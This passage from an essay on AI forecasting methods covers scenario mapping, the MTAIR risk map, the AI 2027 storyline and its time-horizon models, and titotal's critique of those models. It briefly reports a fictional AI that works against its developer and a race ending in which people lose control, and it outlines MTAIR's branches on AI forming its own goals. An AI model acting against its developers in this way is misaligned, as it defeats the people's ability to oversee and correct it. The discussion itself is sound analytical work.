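Gruetzemacher illustrated the method in 2019 with random input distributions and stressed that the resulting map was not a forecast. He proposed repeating the exercise, perhaps once a year, using each map as an input to the next. The maps cover only technology, so planners would then write three or four conventional scenarios around them to add politics and economics.

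A map like this makes changes in a forecast easier to explain than asking experts for the date of human-level AI does. If a first-order technology arrives early, the practitioner can replace one distribution and rerun the simulation, and everyone can see how far the final date moves and why. An expert who changes her mind about human-level AI may not know which piece of news caused the change.

### Two technologies and an uncertain delay

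Gruetzemacher treats the weight on an arrow as the strength of a causal relationship. Before a computer can calculate dates, someone has to turn that strength into a rule, and the choice of rule can affect the results more than the experts' dates do.

Suppose automated AI research depends on two technologies: AI that keeps learning from experience and AI that plans long projects reliably. Suppose also that experts give each a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If automated research requires both, and they arrive independently, the chance that its requirements are met by then is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. If either one is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. If the two always arrive together, perhaps because one breakthrough produces both, the chance is 50 per cent whether research requires both or only one.

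Most real cases probably lie between independence and always arriving together. If an expert thinks that long-term planning has an 80 per cent chance of arriving if continual learning has arrived, the chance of both is 40 per cent and the chance of at least one is 60 per cent. If a practitioner never asks how the two are related, independence is the easiest assumption to make without noticing.

Having the ingredients isn't the same as having the product. Suppose each technology is equally likely to arrive in any of the eight years from 2027 to 2034, which keeps the chance by the end of 2030 at 50 per cent. Building the automated researcher then takes no extra time, two years or four years, with equal chances. In one run of a simulation, continual learning might arrive in 2028 and planning in 2031. If the research needs both and the computer draws a delay of two years, automated research starts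 in 2033. The example is small enough to work out exactly:

| Rule | Chance by end of 2030, no delay | Chance by end of 2030, with delay | Year in which the chance reaches 50%, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both, independent | 25% | 10% | 2034 |
| Always arrive together | 50% | 25% | 2032 |
| Either is enough, independent | 75% | 40% | 2031 |

The experts' forecasts for the two technologies are the same in every row. The delay makes each median date two years later, and the choice of rule moves it by up to three years. Running the simulation more times wouldn't show which rule is right. With 10,000 runs, the result would almost always be within about one percentage point of the exact 25 per cent, but it would be just as precise if the rule were wrong.

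The number of routes the practitioner lists also matters, as the number of British scenarios did for readers who weighted them equally. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists two scenarios with transformative AGI and 20 without it, which might suggest a "neutral" starting guess of 2 in 22, or 9 per cent. The paper points out that a list with the numbers reversed would suggest 91 per cent. It still concludes that AGI is unlikely, partly because it finds many more paths that fail than paths that succeed, but that reason also depends on how it divides up the paths.

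A map avoids simple counting because each node has its own probability, but splitting routes can still distort the total. If any of five independent routes would be enough and each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 41 per cent. If the practitioner splits one route into two variants, treats them as independent, and leaves both at 10 per cent, the total rises to 47 per cent. Dividing a route into steps that must all succeed lowers the total instead, and a later section covers those chains.

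### What the trial produced, and who shaped it

Gruetzemacher tried out his ideas in his 2020 doctoral dissertation, which shares its main title, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, with the 2019 survey. He developed and demonstrated two new mapping techniques, and also used a survey, interviews, an analysis of publications and a Delphi study. In the abstract he reports forecasts from two of the techniques, but doesn't name the techniques or give any dates. He presents the work mainly as a demonstration that the techniques are viable. He travelled to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for it, according to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

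A technique can produce forecasts without producing good ones. In his 2019 paper, Gruetzemacher suggested testing the forecasts with a pilot that included some targets only one to three years away. The results would show whether a larger effort was worth funding. If the dates turned out no better than those from existing methods, researchers could still ask whether making the map had helped people plan. Success on the near targets would support the first-order forecasts, but the arrows to later technologies would remain mostly untested, because nobody can check what a technology leads to until it exists.

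The practitioner's influence is harder to test. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that breaking down the material and combining the answers leaves "significant opportunity for facilitators to exercise their own judgment". He recommends using a team for the whole process, which might catch some individual quirks.

*Forecasting AI Progress*, another of his projects, illustrates this freedom. He and his colleagues asked experts which research questions deserved priority, and 15 of the 32 they invited took part. Four facilitators summarised the answers, merged those they considered equivalent, and arranged the questions in clusters, starting with the topics they thought most interested the participants. A debatable cluster does little harm in a list of research questions, but in a map the same decision can merge two technologies into one node. In the example above, merging continual learning and long-term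 planning would have treated them as always arriving together, which would have doubled the chance of automated research from 25 to 50 per cent before any delay.

Gruetzemacher says that heavy dependence on experts is one of the most obvious weaknesses of his method and the framework around it, but also "one of their greatest strengths". He argues that forecasters have to use judgement because statistical methods can't handle unprecedented events or very large uncertainty. He also mentions the view that only people working closely on advanced AI may be qualified to forecast it. The method still uses data, but mainly to inform the experts.

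His argument is stronger for the arrows than for the first nodes, since no dataset records what reliable planning by machines would make possible. For technologies a few years away, forecasters can often extend existing trends, and Gruetzemacher himself cites research that found statistical forecasts of technology more accurate than those from other methods. Everyone at the 2009 workshop was close to the research and knew the subject as well as anyone, but they still tended to favour the routes they were working on.

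### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led a later mapping project that began with the disagreements instead of the technologies. The project built on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, which laid out some of the main "cruxes", the points on which people's conclusions about AI risk depend. The project's summary, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), draws on a large literature review and discussions with experts.

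The map starts with analogies, such as human evolution, and general beliefs about intelligence. It then covers the technologies that could lead to high-level machine intelligence and how AI might advance from there, including whether it will improve itself or make sudden jumps. Other parts address whether training could produce systems with objectives of their own, how safety research might change the answers, and how people could lose control.

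Drawing all this in one place makes it easier to see where two people disagree. One branch starts with whether advanced AI will act as an agent that pursues goals. The answer affects whether it is likely to modify itself or design successors, which affects how suddenly it could become more capable, and therefore the risk of a catastrophe. If one researcher expects a catastrophe and another doesn't, they might trace their views back along this branch and find that they disagree only about the first node. They could then argue about that node instead of the catastrophe.

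The arrows have a different meaning from Gruetzemacher's. An arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change the estimate for B, even if A doesn't cause B. For example, high scores on a coding test may be good evidence that automated programming is near, but cancelling the test wouldn't delay it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts of how policy would change the dates, and an arrow can support such a forecast only if A causes B. Some of the team's arrows are causal and others aren't, so a policymaker would have to check each one before using it that way.

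In a second stage, the team planned to ask experts for probabilities, let users replace these with their own, and run a Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the chance of a particular catastrophe or of advanced AI by a given date. In 2021 most of this was still a plan. The 2022 summary describes initial software that "can incorporate probability estimates", which does not mean that estimates had been collected for the whole map.

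The team did put numbers into part of it. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis about automating this kind of modelling, includes Manheim's 2021 diagram of the software demonstration. The diagram's "inside view" is a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who had spent months working out the steps by which AI might cause an existential catastrophe. A separate "outside view" is based on more general expectations, and a rule combines the two using weights that someone had to choose. The thesis's *Preface* credits the team with showing that formal models of AI risk arguments were possible, "even if arduously manual".

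Because the map left out most of the numbers, it could show that two people disagree about whether AI will improve itself, but not whether settling that question would change the estimated risk by one percentage point or by thirty. Researchers need to know this to decide which disagreements to study first.

### Several teams, one question

The best way to find out how much a map depends on its makers would be to have several teams map the same question separately. Each team would get the same target definition, evidence and deadline, but choose its own nodes, arrows and rules. The organisers would divide one pool of experts among the teams at random, so that a team couldn't recruit people who shared its views.

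A first step would be to compare the teams' final dates. If their medians fell within two or three years of one another, a reader would have less reason to worry that the result depends on who drew the map. If one team arrived at 2031 and another at 2060, the organisers could find out why by running each team's map with the other team's numbers.

Suppose two teams map the two technologies from the earlier example, without the delay. One team's map requires both technologies, and the other's requires at least one. The first team's experts give each technology a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2030, the second team's experts give each 60 per cent, and both teams assume the technologies are independent.

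| | First group's forecasts | Second group's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Map that requires both | 25% | 36% |
| Map that accepts either | 75% | 84% |

Changing the map moves the result by about 50 percentage points, compared with about 10 for changing the experts. An organiser who saw this pattern would stop asking more people for dates and spend the remaining money on finding out whether automated research needs both technologies. If the experts made most of the difference, the organiser would do better to improve how the teams choose and question them. Real maps would have different nodes as well as different rules, so the teams would need to agree on some shared first-order technologies before they could swap numbers.

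The teams would also have to be independent, which isn't easy in such a small field. Gruetzemacher and Cottier both worked on the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which built on an earlier diagram of Cottier's. Daniel Kokotajlo gave feedback on both that project and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. Organisers could bring in professional forecasters of other technologies and have AI researchers give every team the same technical briefing. Even then, all the teams might overlook the same route.

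## One dated storyline backed by a timing model

AI 2027 follows a single route to advanced AI, at times month by month, whereas a scenario map shows many. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In their story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI that can do all its programming by March 2027. That AI speeds up research so much that by about the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence, or AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental work. The authors backed the dates with statistical models and have revised their forecasts several times since.

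### The case for one concrete future

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wrote AI 2027 because it knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Writing one requires decisions that a general forecaster can skip. For example, "AI will speed up AI research" doesn't specify how many AI systems the company has doing research, whether the government knows about them, or what a rival does in the meantime. A scenario writer who has reached the summer of 2027 has to answer all of these questions consistently. The team says this work made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was.

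Dated detail also makes errors easier to see later. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a routine of writing a concrete trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else, and then adjusting the forecast's speed. In the storyline, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, which the authors now think was probably wrong. If they had written only that rivalry with China would grow, they would have had nothing to correct.

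In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he anticipated the spread of chatbots and the practice of having models reason step by step before they answer. This gave the team some reason to think a detailed scenario could be accurate. But this is only one scenario, and people might have forgotten it if its predictions had been wrong.

### How the authors wrote it

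The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending.

For 2025 and 2026, the writers relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, the AI in the story starts to speed up its own development, so they raised their projections above those trends. They warn that their uncertainty grows substantially from that point. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and AI companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. An exercise can suggest a reaction the writers hadn't thought of, but it is weak evidence of what a real president would do.

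The story splits in late 2027, when OpenBrain finds signs that its most advanced AI is working against it and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, OpenBrain races on and people lose control. In the other, it slows down, replaces the AI with systems it can monitor more easily, and people stay in charge. The authors wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so readers shouldn't take the two endings as equally likely. The second ending is only somewhat hopeful. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the default result of successful alignment as power passing to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

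### What a time horizon measures

The timing models start from a measure called the time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an AI's chance of success to the time a person needs:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) note in *Timelines Forecast* that METR's horizons shrink about fivefold if the AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, an AI with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour would complete 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks.

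The hours measure how long a task takes a human, so an AI with a one-hour horizon may finish the work in a few minutes. It may not be able to do everything that takes a programmer an hour. METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and need little knowledge of a large existing program, while much of the work in a software company lacks clear instructions or requires that knowledge.

METR found that the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every three and a half months from 2024, although only a few data points support the faster rate. In AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the forecasters respond to the criticism that they rely too much on such trends by calling a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

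### From a time horizon to a date

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder". A company has one when it could use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Their simpler model, time-horizon extension, has seven main inputs. Lifland gave each range in the table an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value.

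| Input | Lifland's median and range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes, no range | Measured by METR |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judged |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Fitted trends, weighed by judgement |
| Shape of growth | Three options, with a probability for each | Judged, with some support from recent data |
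| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Fitted price trends, roughly halved by judgement |
| Lead of companies' private models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judged |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | Judged |

The two forecasters differ most on one input, the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work. Lifland thought that an AI would need a horizon of about six months on real projects, measured against the best programmers. He raised that to ten years on METR's tasks because they are easier than real projects and METR doesn't measure against the very best programmers.

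The model converts a horizon into a date by first counting how many times the starting point of 15 minutes must double to reach that horizon. At 2,000 hours per work year, a ten-year horizon is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting point, which takes log₂(80,000) = 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's horizon of a month and a half takes about 10.

The time this takes depends on whether each doubling is as long as the one before. If doublings always take d months, then n of them take d × n. The forecasters also allowed for "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, for a total of d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1. They had two reasons for this option. The trend had recently sped up, and for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. They weren't sure that this second reason would hold for AI. With d at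 4.5 months, the calculation comes out as follows:

| Shape of growth | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to a 1.5-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes the same time | 45% | 50% | 73 | 45 |
| Each takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% | 37 | 29 |
| Each takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% | 168 | 71 |

Counting from March 2025, the model reaches Lifland's ten-year horizon in 2028, 2031 or 2039, depending on the shape of the growth curve. It then adds time for the AI to become fast and cheap, and subtracts the companies' private lead. It also moves the date earlier because AI that helps with research should speed up the development of later AI.

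A Monte Carlo simulation then turns these inputs into a range of dates. Lifland's median from this model was August 2027, earlier than all three dates above, largely because of the assumed help from AI along the way. So although METR's measurements are the best-known part of the model, judgements about the future of AI research strongly influenced the date. The critic known as titotal has disputed several of those judgements, especially the superexponential curve.

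### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on a second model. It starts by estimating when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks that the Centre for Future Generations also used. The forecasters judged that the best human would score about 1.5 with eight hours per task. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores over time, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

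An AI that does well on RE-Bench would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so the forecasters listed the gaps it would have to close. It would need to handle month-long tasks, very large programs, vague instructions without automatic checks, several connected projects, and the particular work of an AI company, and do all of it quickly and cheaply. They estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the pace of 2024, and added time for anything they had missed. Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and Jurkovic's to about 33. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave estimates that total about 75. These totals are only a rough guide, since the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians. The simulation then shortens the total to allow for help from AI.

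Most of these figures are judgements. Lifland estimated the gap between tasks with automatic checks and tasks without them by first guessing that removing the checks from RE-Bench would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10 because real work is even harder to check, then kept only 10 to 50 per cent of the result because earlier progress would have closed part of the gap. He had a language model combine the three ranges, and the result, 0.8 to 45 months, seemed about right to him. His median was six months, while FutureSearch's was 18. Listing the steps lets readers see where the two forecasts differ, which final dates alone would not show, but it doesn't add evidence for the guesses.

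The code also had a mistake. Lifland and Jurkovic intended to assume that, in a typical case, AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code used 3.06. They disclosed in December 2025 that the error had moved the model's median by about nine months.

In April 2025 this model gave medians of late 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After adjusting for factors outside the models, the forecasters gave "all-things-considered" medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033. Lifland moved his later because the model might be flawed or incomplete. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added about a year because governments might intervene and leading companies might stumble or not prioritize superhuman coders.

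### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) uses a single model in place of the two timing models and a separate forecast of what would happen after coding was automated. Its new target is the automated coder, which is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

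In the new model, time horizons depend on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The forecasters judge what time horizon an automated coder needs, and the model converts that into an amount of effective compute. How soon effective compute reaches that amount depends on the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and how much AI helps them. Better AI does more of the coding, which speeds up research, which produces better AI. The model also covers the later automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and the progress from there to superintelligence.

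The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the previous model's. Much of the difference arose because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point.

The August 2026 version of the model relies less on time horizons. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other ways to estimate the required effective compute. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

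A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extend the trend in uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at 5 months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that is around May 2028.

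These inputs also rest on judgement. To estimate present uplift, Kokotajlo drew on a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. METR thought its own figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, and the survey figure was probably too high. Between the staff surveys, uplift minus 1 had doubled about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months, and he chose five months, partly out of respect for two colleagues who thought growth was slower.

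All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. But the methods aren't fully independent, because the same few people chose the inputs for all of them. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while choosing the inputs, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift figures.

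### How the medians moved

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* set out Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Some early figures were reconstructed from old statements. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they reported in April.

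| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some of these changes followed news about AI. Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. At the end of 2024 he moved it to 2032, partly because RE-Bench scores were higher than he expected. By November 2025, Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat slower than in AI 2027.

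Other changes came from arguments or corrections to the models. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him, although he suspected that recent events had made him receptive to it. In May 2025, Lifland revised both timing models after comments from a critic, Peter Johnson. The revisions moved the median date for a superhuman coder 18 months later in one model and 15 months later in the other, without any new measurement of AI. The largest correction accounted better for diminishing returns to research, and added 13 months to the time-horizon model's median and 8 months to the other's. Lifland's later move to 2035 followed early results from the AI Futures Model, so it also came largely from a change in method.

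The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of the delay. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their new data included an updated version of METR's measure and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, partly because the new models kept to the faster trend and partly because of their reanalysis of older results.

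Kokotajlo made another change that was closer to pure judgement, because METR's data can show how fast the time horizon is growing but not how long a horizon an automated coder needs. He had thought it would need an 80 per cent time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower this to one year. That removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, which at a constant four months each brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift.

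The most recent update, in August, changed the medians only slightly. The AI Futures Project describes the new forecasts as a little earlier, and Kokotajlo set his date for an automated coder one month before the model's. A reader who had looked at Kokotajlo's forecast page commented on the AI Futures Project post that Kokotajlo's AGI median was November 2028. Lifland still adds time for undiscovered mistakes, but less than in 2025, because the team has tested the new model more thoroughly.

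### The most likely year, the median and the year in the title

The mode of a forecast is its most likely year, which can differ from the median, the year by which the event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, and less than 10 per cent in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the total doesn't pass 50 per cent until then. Even though 2027 is the most likely year, the forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the event won't happen that year.

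Forecasts of when an AI milestone will arrive often have a long tail of late dates, because the milestone can arrive only a few years earlier than expected but many decades later. In Lifland's original benchmarks-and-gaps model, the most likely arrival year for a superhuman coder was 2027, the median was December 2028, and the 80 per cent range ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

The storyline has its own date, which doesn't have to match either figure. The team began its first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The team considered setting the story about a year later, but decided the rewriting would take a lot of time and wouldn't change the implications. At the time, Lifland thought the storyline was faster than about 80 per cent of the futures he considered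 possible.

Readers could easily miss most of this. The title included the year 2027, and the story had AI taking over programming in March of that year. Kokotajlo's move to a 2028 median was mentioned in a footnote. Someone who read only the story had good reason to think its authors expected these events in 2027.

The confusion grew when the AI Futures Model came out. The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the "possible destruction of humanity", and several other outlets ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project replied that the articles had compared different quantities. The old figure was a mode, and the new one was the date the model gave with every input set to its median, which can differ from the median of the simulation. The new date also used Lifland's inputs, although the articles presented it as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for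 AGI moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Measuring from 2027, the year in the scenario's title, adds another year.

The authors say they never claimed to be confident of 2027 and stated their uncertainty several times in AI 2027. They also concede that the comparison was tricky because they hadn't displayed the old medians or the new mode very prominently. They added a paragraph to the foreword and made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on the model's website. The 2025 timing forecast now carries a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The text supports their defence, but a footnoted caveat does little to correct the impression of confidence that the date in the title gives.

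The mode and the median can even move in opposite directions, so reporting only one can mislead. According to the same reader's comment, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 in August 2026, while his median moved earlier, from about mid-2029 to November 2028. This can happen when a forecaster narrows a forecast by moving some probability from both 2027 and the 2030s to 2028.

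### What the forecasts assume

In their 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains. The all-things-considered figures are harder to interpret because FutureSearch added time on the grounds that governments might intervene, which the stated conditions seem to rule out.

The same ambiguity affected the later forecasts. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its supporting material had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but that the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question and some had assumed the opposite. Starting that month, all its forecasts are conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible". Some of the small change between April and August may therefore reflect the clearer condition rather than a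 new view of AI.

An estimate of when automated coders will actually arrive has to include the chance of a slowdown. A forecaster might give a 50 per cent chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028 if development goes as fast as it can. If a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent.

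## The objection that the modeller's choices decide the result

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger and computational physicist titotal argued that dates from the simulations behind AI 2027 deserved no more trust than dates in a story, though a simulated date can look less like someone's opinion. After working through the published code, titotal concluded that the models' basic structure had little support from data or theory, so the early dates came mainly from the forecasters' choices. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Their full reply, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepted several of the charges but not the conclusion.

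### A curve that reaches infinity

The main dispute is over the "superexponential" option, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The forecasters described the curve in words, and titotal worked out the equation.

Let T be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each later doubling is shorter. The first n doublings take

t = T + T(1−α) + T(1−α)² + … + T(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − (1−α)ⁿ) / α.

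As n grows, (1−α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes T/α. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for n and multiplying the starting horizon H₀ by 2ⁿ gives the horizon after t months:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1−α)).

With the forecasters' starting point of 15 minutes, this becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). The table compares it with growth at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months and counts 2,000 hours as a work year.

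| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 work years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 work years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two curves are hard to tell apart in the first year. The accelerating curve, counted from March 2025, reaches infinity in December 2028, after which the formula gives meaningless answers. Titotal accepted that this alone doesn't make the curve wrong, since it could be a fair approximation over a short period, and the simulation stops using it once the AI reaches the required horizon.

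The limit T/α doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon can barely do anything, so it shouldn't be a year or so away from replacing the best programmers.

The AI Futures Project replied that the test should have changed the doubling time as well as the starting horizon. It argued that doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each is 10 per cent shorter than the last and the doubling time is 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes, the first doubling takes about 16 years and all 36 take about 160 years, a far more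 sensible answer than 2026.

The reply deals with the nanosecond test, but the date still depends heavily on T and α. If T is 7 months instead of 4.5, the curve reaches infinity after 70 months. If T stays at 4.5 months but α is 5 per cent, it takes 90 months. The original simulation drew T from a range but kept α at exactly 10 per cent in every run. titotal called this "crazy" for one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland let α vary in his May 2025 revision.

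Titotal also objected that the forecasters had treated the 15-minute starting horizon as exact. The forecasters replied that uncertainty about it wouldn't matter much, and the arithmetic mostly supports this. Doubling the starting horizon brings the forecast date forward by 4.5 months if every doubling takes the same time, and by less than one month on the accelerating curve to Lifland's ten-year requirement.

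### Reasons to expect acceleration

One of the forecasters' reasons for the accelerating curve was that companies now released their models sooner after training, which they suggested meant growth was even faster than it looked. Titotal pointed out that it meant growth was slower than it looked, because if older models had waited longer for release, the gaps between models were longer than the release dates implied. The forecasters agreed to remove the argument.

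They kept the argument that longer tasks get easier to master, because a person who can manage a one-year project has most of the skills for a two-year project, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Titotal doubted that this holds even for people, since an amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials but a year's job takes experience. Long tasks might be harder still for language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples, because far fewer examples of long tasks exist.

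Lifland tried to estimate by intuition how much easier each doubling was than the one before, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave him 7 per cent, and comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave him 30 per cent. He settled on 8 per cent for the AI Futures Model, partly because 30 per cent fitted the past badly. He described these estimates as weak evidence, but better than most of what was available.

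The other surviving argument starts from the definition of a time horizon. If an AI could do at least 80 per cent of the tasks people can do, however long they are, its 80 per cent horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if people can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, growth must speed up at some point. Titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, because taken literally it refers to a task that would take a person forever. The forecasters answered that the AI only has to match people at every length of task, not do things people can't.

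Their answer makes sense of an infinite time horizon but doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay steady until AI reaches a horizon of a year, or a hundred years, and accelerate only afterwards, so an automated coder might arrive before the acceleration does. The forecasters concede that this is conceivable but think the acceleration would probably appear earlier. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a main author of the original time-horizon study also accepts that growth will probably accelerate eventually. He adds that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to how strongly growth accelerates, and that there is little data on this.

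After considering all this, the forecasters decided that their original 45 per cent for acceleration had been too low.

### Running the model backwards

A model that describes how AI progress works should roughly reproduce the past when run backwards. Titotal tried this with Jurkovic's median inputs. The curve labelled "exponential" came fairly close to METR's past measurements, but the accelerating curve missed them badly.

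Titotal traced part of the problem to the formula for how much AI speeds up AI research, which the model applied to every growth curve. The formula implied, when run backwards, that progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent. For earlier years the formula gave a speed-up below 1, which makes no sense because 1 is the speed of research without AI tools.

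The forecasters traced this to the coding mistake, described in the previous section, that had made their median nine months too early. After they fixed it, the accelerating curve matched the past much better and the exponential curve matched it worse. They admitted that the good match was largely luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

They also argued against relying heavily on such tests, because METR's early measurements are few and noisy, and come from three sets of tasks joined together. The blogger Zvi defended them in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thought the acceleration would begin only when AI became useful for research, so nobody should expect the curve to fit 2020. Both defences are reasonable, but if they excuse a poor match with the past, a good match can't be evidence for the curve either. The case for acceleration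 then rests on the arguments about long tasks and infinite horizons.

The forecasters fixed all the problems that titotal and Peter Johnson had found and made some smaller changes of their own. Together, these revisions moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

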